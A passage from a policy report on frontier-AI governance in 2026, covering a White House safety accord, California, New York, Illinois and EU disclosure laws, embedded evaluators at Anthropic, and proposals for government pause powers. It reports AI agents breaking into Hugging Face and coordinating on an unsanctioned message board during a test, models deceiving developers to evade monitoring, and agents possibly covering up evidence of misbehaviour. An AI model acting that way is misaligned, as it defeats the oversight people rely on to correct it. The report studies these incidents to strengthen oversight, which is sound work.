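- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

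The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards. A president's approval does not by itself protect such meetings from an antitrust suit. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval gave no immunity to oil companies that had propped up petrol prices.

None of this is legally binding, except to the extent that consumer-protection law covers broken public promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving them legal force.

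Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent auditor might have taken those warnings more seriously.

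The accord advances Amodei's first step more than his second. It calls for outside assessment, but not for evaluators with the same access as employees. None of its four layers limits the pace of development or requires a company to stop when a control fails. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, so legislators may hear of a failure only if the company chooses to tell them.

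## Disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union

The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 lets each company decide what to tell the government about a failed safeguard. California and the European Union had already limited that choice by law, and New York and Illinois will begin to do so in January 2027. These laws mainly require a company to publish its own safety framework, follow it and report some of what goes wrong. They do not set a level of danger at which a developer must stop.

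### From published policy to legal duty

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten subjects, including how they set capability thresholds, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of using their own models internally. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model.

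Before 2026, a company that ignored its published framework risked little except its reputation. Now California's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. The company may still change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. California would therefore let a developer delete a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but could sue a developer that broke a promise still in its published framework.

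New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's law closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, whereas California's law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" them. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay for the office's work.

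Earlier versions of the New York law were tougher. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%. They had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that legislators also dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections.

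Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company every year from 2028. The auditor sees unredacted documents and judges whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's main requirements, which include following its own framework. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. An earlier draft of California's law would have required similar audits, but the final law does not. The draft would have delayed them until 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State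 Assembly.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers models on the European market wherever their developers are based. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses such a risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can meet those rules. Signing the code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

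A signatory to the code must write and implement a framework, and must send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the rules, within five business days of confirming the framework. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that the signatory must send the office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. The code comes closer than the state laws to requiring companies to hold back models. Before a release, the company must decide whether the model's risks are acceptable, and if they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. However, the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

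| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million | As in California | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
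| Must the company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, if it has signed the code |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Internal deployment | Confidential summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | As in California, but the state must agree to any other schedule | As in New York | Framework must take account of models the company is developing or using |
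| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who assess or manage safety risks | No protection in the act itself | As in California | EU whistleblower directive, and a reporting tool at the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) is the source for the European deadlines. It also states that a signatory must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

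### What counts as an incident

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, and the definition is narrow. It covers four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

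The fourth kind does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the deception. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

If a foreign government stole the weights of a company's best model, the theft would not meet this definition, and so would not be reportable, until that government hurt someone with them. By then, the state could do little about the theft. Yet fear of such a theft was one of Anthropic's stated reasons for delaying pretraining in November 2026.

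The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder case. There is no sign that OpenAI's agents killed or injured anyone or did damage on the scale of $1 billion, so California's law would have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. Their unsanctioned message board might be evidence of that. The exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI was testing their hacking rather than their honesty. A lawyer could argue either side, and a law meant to warn the government about models escaping control should make clear whether such an incident must be reported.

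The European code also requires a company to review its framework if a near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable.

### What the government learns about internal deployment

California requires each large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Each developer must also explain in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company. These rules cover models that no customer has seen, including those that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told *Axios* they feared.

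California's internal-use summaries are confidential. The state's law expressly allows officials to pass incident reports to the legislature and the federal government, but it does not mention sharing the summaries. New York's law allows its office to share both with other government bodies. That makes New York's summaries more useful to lawmakers who want to know why a company has stopped using a model.

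California also protects some employees who report risks. Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the attorney general or a federal authority, even if their employer has broken no law. If they show that the report contributed to the company punishing them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

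The new protections do not cover an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for risk, though California's general whistleblower law still covers reports of violations. They also do not cover talking to a reporter, as the *Axios* sources did. If one of those sources has a job the protections cover and takes the same concerns to the attorney general, lawmakers would have better evidence than an anonymous quotation, because the attorney general can ask for the test results.

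### A six-week pause under each law

Suppose a company that is large enough to be covered by all these laws, and has signed the European code, is training a new model. On 1 March 2027 its testers find that the model can give expert help in making a biological weapon. The company stops training that day, improves its safeguards and resumes six weeks later, on 12 April. It releases the model in July.

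On 1 March the company does not have to file an incident report in any of the three states, because a dangerous capability does not count as an incident until it causes harm. It would have to report to New York and Illinois by 4 March, and to California by 16 March, if the testers also found that the model had been deceiving the company's monitoring outside any test of its honesty and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely.

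In Europe, the Commission should already know that the model exists, because developers must notify it when a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold or when they know it will. The discovery may also require the company to review its framework, since a material change in a model's capabilities can be grounds for a review under the code.

None of the four sets of rules requires a company to report the pause itself. But if the company has promised in its framework to stop training when a model shows this ability, it is now legally required to stop, and California could seek a penalty if it continued. Without such a promise, the company can choose whether to stop.

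The first official notice might come in the company's summary of risks from internal use. If the company sent its last summary on 15 February, the next is due on 15 May, more than a month after training resumed. But the summary covers only those risks, so a company that had kept the model away from its staff might have nothing to include.

On 12 April the company can resume without asking permission or telling anyone. If its framework set conditions for restarting, the company must have met them, but it decides for itself whether it has. If it rewrites those conditions the same morning, the AI Office must receive the new text by 19 April, while Californians and New Yorkers may have to wait until 12 May for the text and the reasons for the change.

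The company must disclose the most when it releases the model in July. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the steps it took under its framework. Those steps should include the pause if the framework required it. The company must also give the AI Office a separate report before the model goes on sale. If the company had decided never to release the model, the public might not have learned of the danger.

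These laws would require even less disclosure about a delay like the one Anthropic announced in November 2026. Anthropic had not begun pretraining, so there was no model to test, and its reasons for waiting came from its security plans and what it had learned from earlier models.

The state laws may do more to deter companies from falsely claiming to have paused for safety than to reveal real pauses. They forbid frontier developers to make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company could break that rule by blaming safety for a delay that late chips had caused. The European code would help an investigator prove such a case, because signatories must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

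New York could close part of the gap without passing another law. The RAISE Act lets the new office it creates consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office could try to require developers to send a short confidential notice whenever they stop or restart training for safety reasons, including the finding that prompted the decision. A company might challenge the rule in court, but the notice would take little effort, and officials would learn of the danger while the pause was still in effect.

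### Enforcement up to December 2026

The European Union has been the most visibly active enforcer. The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission could evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) says the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

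In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the Commission's AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. The office's power to demand what a company chose to leave out of a blog post is an advantage over voluntary disclosure.

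Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the act regulates models on the European market, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. The code covers development before a model goes on sale, but it interprets the act and cannot extend it. Under the narrower reading, European regulators would have little power over models that a company keeps for its own use. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, notes that on 16 November the AI Office briefed the act's advisory forum on its enforcement work.

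California's record is much harder to judge. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state does not have to start producing annual summaries, which omit companies' names, until 2027. The public would not know whether officials received many reports or none in the law's first year.

### The federal attempt to override state laws

In late 2025 the White House issued an executive order meant to limit state AI laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the order's two main tools as Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress can override a state law by passing a statute (preemption), and a court can strike it down.

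Despite the order, New York completed its law three months later, and Illinois passed another. Before signing the Illinois law, Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar, Capitol News Illinois reported. In July, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advised companies to prepare for all three state laws and treated a binding federal system as only a possibility.

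The state laws allow for a federal system. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California, New York and Illinois all let a company meet their incident-reporting rules by following federal rules that the state accepts as equivalent. Illinois accepts federal rules as a substitute only if they also require independent audits. A federal statute that overrode the state laws without replacing them would remove both the duty to follow a published framework and the new whistleblower protections. Any bill that replaces the state laws should therefore impose duties at least as strong.

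### When a broken safety promise becomes consumer deception

Consumer-protection law already applies to safety promises, whatever happens to the state AI laws. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The commission considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

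Facebook is the best-known example. In 2011 the commission accused the company of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook settled and accepted an order about its privacy practices. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The 2011 case cost the company little directly, because the commission can usually fine a company only after it has broken an earlier order or a specific rule.

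A developer that advertises its models as safe because it pauses when they become dangerous, and then doesn't pause, could face a similar case, but it would be harder to win than a privacy case. Customers read privacy settings, but few have read a safety framework, so the commission would have to show that the promise mattered to them. A company that openly changes its policy has not clearly deceived anyone who buys the product afterwards. A statement such as "we take safety seriously" is also too vague to prove false.

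The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is now looking at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that have said most about restraint. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, linked the inquiry to scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, then first reported that the commission had subpoenaed both companies. CBS News also covered the subpoenas in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

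Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarises what a person familiar with the inquiry told *Axios*. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards. The commission also plans to make top executives testify. Investigators would build a deception case by comparing what a company told its customers with what its staff knew. The documents might also show why OpenAI stopped training in September, but the commission has no duty to publish them.

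A subpoena does not establish wrongdoing. The inquiry also protects people as consumers, but most of the people a rogue model might hurt have bought nothing from its developer. California's ban on misleading statements fits better because it covers catastrophic risk directly and does not require that a customer was misled.

### Do these laws reward vague promises?

Suppose two developers publish frameworks in California. The first promises to stop training if a model passes a certain weapons test, and to resume only after outside experts have failed to get dangerous help from it. The second promises to "consider appropriate measures, which may include a pause". Both build a model that passes the test and carry on training. The first developer has broken the law but the second probably hasn't, even though they did the same thing.

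A competent lawyer would therefore advise the first company to write more like the second. Anthropic's separate compliance document, which Nathan Calvin considers weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy, is consistent with this. But the laws are not the only cause of vagueness. Anthropic began to loosen its promises in 2024, before any of these laws took effect, and companies have always had reason to keep their options open.

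The strength of the incentive depends partly on the size of the penalties. For a company with $500 million in revenue, California's threshold for a large company, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For one with $50 billion, it is 0.002%. Few companies would rewrite a policy or keep an expensive promise to avoid a penalty that small. Fear of a public lawsuit probably matters more. In Europe, the second company's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, enough to make it keep its promises and choose them very carefully. Raising American penalties without setting rules for what a framework must contain would give companies more reason to promise nothing.

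The obvious remedy is for the law to set minimum content for companies' frameworks. California requires frameworks to cover ten subjects, including internal deployment, but a general paragraph on each may be enough. Under the more demanding European code, a company's framework must divide risks into tiers, justify the tiers and describe the safeguards the company would need at each one. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. METR (2025) outlined what a framework under the code should contain, including safety margins, a record of changes and scientific standards for tests.

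These rules can force a company to write a specific framework, but that framework can still be lenient. A developer could set the threshold for its top tier so high that no model would reach it for years, and the excellent safeguards it described for that tier would not apply until then. The code's requirement that frameworks be "state-of-the-art" gives the AI Office some grounds to object, especially if competitors have set lower thresholds. The state laws contain no comparable standard. Illinois's auditors will be able to report that a company followed its framework, but a company with a weak framework will easily pass the audit.

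Legislators could deal with the worst of the problem through a modest addition to the law. They could require every company to specify in its framework which test result would make it stop training, who would make that decision and what would have to change before training resumed. A company unwilling to commit to stopping would have to write that no result would make it stop. Developers could still set the threshold too high, but customers, investors and legislators could compare thresholds across companies. A company with no stopping point could also no longer obscure that fact with phrases such as "appropriate measures".

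## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

A law could require every developer to name the test result that would make it stop training. Someone would still have to check whether a model had produced that result and whether training then stopped, and nobody outside the company can see either. In October 2026 Anthropic began admitting embedded evaluators from METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. These evaluators have much the same access as employees and might be able to see both.

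### What an evaluator can see from the inside

Pre-release testers get a nearly finished model and limited time to find out what it can do. They may discover that the model is dangerous, but they never see the training schedule, the computing records or what staff have been doing with the model in the meantime. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who watch models during training, follow the decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to employees.

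To verify a pause in training, an evaluator would mainly need the original schedule and the computing records. The computing records are hard to fake because a large run occupies so many chips for so long.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 200,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they can perform about 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations in six weeks. If an evaluator can match 95% of that work to known projects, the unexplained 5% is about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is roughly a seventh of the threshold for California's law, and too little for a secret run on the scale of a frontier model. The check works only if the evaluator knows about all the company's chips, including rented ones, and has examined the supposed small experiments closely enough to be sure they are not pieces of one large run.

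Outside evaluators could use records of internal deployment to verify Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, but not to verify a training pause. Incident records and test results show why a company stopped, and whether it had equally good reasons to stop earlier but carried on. Company announcements would not reveal those earlier cases.

The company's own software produces nearly all of these records, and AI agents increasingly run that software. METR's *Updates* warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, so companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as part of their critical security.

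Even so, a pause is easier to verify than most of what developers tell the public about safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face report but was writing for herself, thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence before anyone talks of auditing. Her argument applies much more to the reasons for a pause than to the pause itself, because whether a training run started in November is a simple question of fact.

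### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, which covered February to July 2026. METR had far less access for this review. Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the argument on several claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (roughly, the skill to do harm unnoticed) and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone undetected. It also claims that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if Anthropic was wrong about a model.

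*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers took on the work before Anthropic announced employee-like access. Under the old terms, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. METR made small changes after the company commented but kept all its conclusions.

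The outside evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. They believed this mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

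If models are safe because they are weak, that assurance does not extend to stronger models, and Anthropic itself acknowledged in the report's limitations that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. METR's reasoning was therefore grounds for another assessment before the next big training run, which a legislator who heard only that METR agreed the risk was low might not have realized. METR's review gives some independent support to the delay that Anthropic announced six weeks later, although METR was not writing about a delay.

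METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read all 186 pages of the public report would have overrated the monitoring and could not have discovered the mistake alone.

### What greater access made possible

Two weeks later METR published a deeper examination of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time it had the private version of the risk report and extensive other unpublished data.

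In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as large but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

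Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend partly on whether AI progress has doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders could not check that kind of judgement in February, when Anthropic placed Opus 4.6 below a threshold.

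Other experts still could not check METR's assessment. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it also said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which would make other experts especially want to see it.

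Anthropic has a reasonable motive for the redactions, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help rivals do so. But that does not justify keeping the evidence from a government official who is bound to secrecy.

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in came closer to letting readers judge for themselves. Cotra concedes that METR withheld the prompts and code it used, but she thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. No test of a finished model would have uncovered the agents' message board or shown how they coordinated over several days. On 30 September, five weeks after the report came out, METR's president testified about the incident at a Senate hearing on rogue AI. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts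 about what people had observed AI systems doing.

Preparing records for an outside evaluator can lead a company to find problems it had missed. When Anthropic first searched its hacking tests for escapes, it missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, dating from January, in addition to the three the company had disclosed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

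### Who pays, who publishes and who can end it

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. It gave six METR staff company equipment and desks, and kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic gave up the veto it had held over the October review. METR is allowed to disclose that Anthropic has redacted something, and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material.

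Anthropic does not pay METR, which is funded by donations. METR does accept access and free tokens (use of the models) from several AI companies, and it uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two more evaluators: SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It also mentions early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially.

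Accenture is the awkward case because Anthropic pays it, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to large companies. It would lose some of that business if it reported that Claude was unsafe.

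Anthropic can end any of these arrangements, since no law required it to start them. The company concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### Friends, salaries and free tokens

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also houses some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also says that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that had been financed by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic.

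METR's published conflict-of-interest policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. Disclosure helps readers judge how much to discount a finding, but it doesn't make the evaluator more independent. METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claims about the risk from automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. A team protecting its friends would be unlikely to have written that, or the sentence about the early warning threshold. However, METR agreed in both of its autumn reviews that the overall risk was low, and it has not yet had to publish a finding about Anthropic that would prevent a major launch by the company.

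Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. This rules METR out as a supervisor of everything Anthropic does, but it is a much weaker objection to having METR check whether one training run stopped. Small teams have found a lot when the question was narrow. For example, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents after attacking it for three weeks.

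Karpf worries about salaries. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects an evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay to apply for one eventually. If the pay matches, he adds, it will come from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, enough to pay about 177 people $400,000 for one year if it spent the money on nothing else, so it could match those salaries for a modest team. But matching salaries would not stop an evaluator from hoping for Anthropic shares, and the people best able to judge a frontier model are also the people its developer most wants to hire.

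The free tokens matter in a similar way. Evaluators have to use a model to test it, so some free use is unavoidable. But METR also relies on free tokens for its other work, which would suffer if it lost them in a dispute with the companies that supply them.

Gyges and Karpf both object that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. The scandal that would follow offers some protection, but a company could more easily show the evaluators less, or let them see everything and redact most of what they wrote. The November assessment suggests which of these two lawmakers should watch for.

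### Bank supervisors and Enron's auditor

Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf replied that a closer match was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books until the energy company collapsed in 2001. METR had earlier said that it did not claim to audit companies or provide meaningful oversight.

| | US bank supervisors | Andersen at Enron | METR at Anthropic |
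|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | A government agency | The company | The company |
| Who pays? | Banks, through fees the agency sets | The company, which also bought other services | Donors, with free tokens from AI companies |
| Can the company send them away? | No | Yes, but it had to disclose the change | Yes |
| Can they order changes? | Yes | No, but they could refuse to approve the accounts | No |
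| Does the public see their findings? | Mostly not | Only a short formal opinion | Yes, after redactions |

Karpf is right that supervisors sit inside large American banks because the government puts them there. They can see any record they ask for, and their agencies can fine a bank, forbid a practice or remove an executive. METR can do none of this. But these powers only help if supervisors use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had identified many of the problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them in time. Supervisors' warnings are also confidential, so depositors didn't know about them. METR has better terms for publication than bank supervisors do.

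Federal law had required audits of listed companies since the 1930s, so Andersen was at Enron by legal requirement, much as the bank supervisors are at banks, though Karpf describes the case as what happens to independent monitoring without government enforcement. The law did let Enron choose its auditor. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. These fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was the most important client of the Houston office that handled its account. Enron's chief accounting officer had previously worked at Andersen. When an Andersen accounting expert objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off the account.

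The Enron case is a warning about the arrangement with Accenture more than the one with METR. For Accenture as a whole, $1 billion over five years would be a tiny share of revenue, but the people who evaluate Claude will belong to Faculty, a specialist unit whose managers may depend on the contract much as Andersen's Houston partners depended on Enron. The warning also applies to Illinois, because the state's new audit law leaves each developer to hire its own auditor.

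After Enron, Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also required lead auditors to leave an account after five years, made audit team members wait a year before taking a senior finance job with the client, and set up a board to inspect the auditors. All four rules would suit AI evaluators. The waiting period would address Karpf's worry about the revolving door, though it would have to cover technical jobs too.

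### Taking the choice away from the company

Congress did not stop companies from choosing their auditors, and there is good evidence that it matters who chooses. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the firms that measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors reported 7% of plants to be over the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to wrongly report a reading as within the limit, and the plants they visited then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from assigning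 the auditors by lot.

A government could run AI evaluation in much the same way. Every frontier developer would pay into a fund, an agency would assign and rotate evaluators, and a second team would repeat a sample of their tests. Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or government funding, so it would find this hard to oppose. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed in remarks reported by EconoTimes that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. To make its tests repeatable, the first team would have to record exactly what it did.

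Frontier models are harder to measure than smokestacks, and far fewer people are qualified to evaluate them. Because only a handful of organisations are competent, assignment by lot would send the same few to every developer. METR is already in this position, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An evaluator that knows the secrets of four rivals is an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and probed its systems earlier in 2026, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

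Antitrust lawyers would also want assurance that evaluators did not pass one company's plans to another. David Sacks has charged that a joint slowdown would create a cartel. That charge does not apply to an evaluator who reports on a single company, but it would have some merit if rivals learned one another's pace of development through evaluators. Using a separate team for each developer and banning the sharing of commercial plans would address most of this concern.

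Assigning evaluators to a company would achieve little if the company could still keep them out. In November, Amodei included embedded evaluators among his principles for legislation. A statute could give them rights that Anthropic's voluntary terms do not, including the right to enter, to see training schedules and computing records, and to stay until the agency that appointed them decides otherwise. It could also settle the problem of redactions by sending the full findings to the agency and a redacted version to the public, and by giving evaluators the right METR already has to tell readers when something important is missing. The evaluators would also need a duty that no developer has yet accepted, which is to tell the agency within days if a company announces that it has stopped training for safety but has not stopped, or never planned to start that training.

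## Proposals to let government block or pause frontier models

An outside evaluator can warn the government about a dangerous model, but the United States has no law designed to let the government stop it. When the Commerce Department wanted to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it relied on export controls. That same week, Amodei proposed a law designed to let the government block dangerous models.

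### Amodei's June proposal

For years Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so lawmakers risked creating paperwork and missing the real problems. By June he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules. His main evidence was the capabilities of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld in April, rather than the company's decision to withhold it.

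Amodei's company published its Advanced AI Framework with the essay. The proposal would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test, which California lacks, is a useful addition because a company that kept its best models for its own use might earn little from them.

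The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* gives the deadlines in the framework. Each developer would have to:

- let a qualified outsider test its models in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse
- publish a risk report at least every six months
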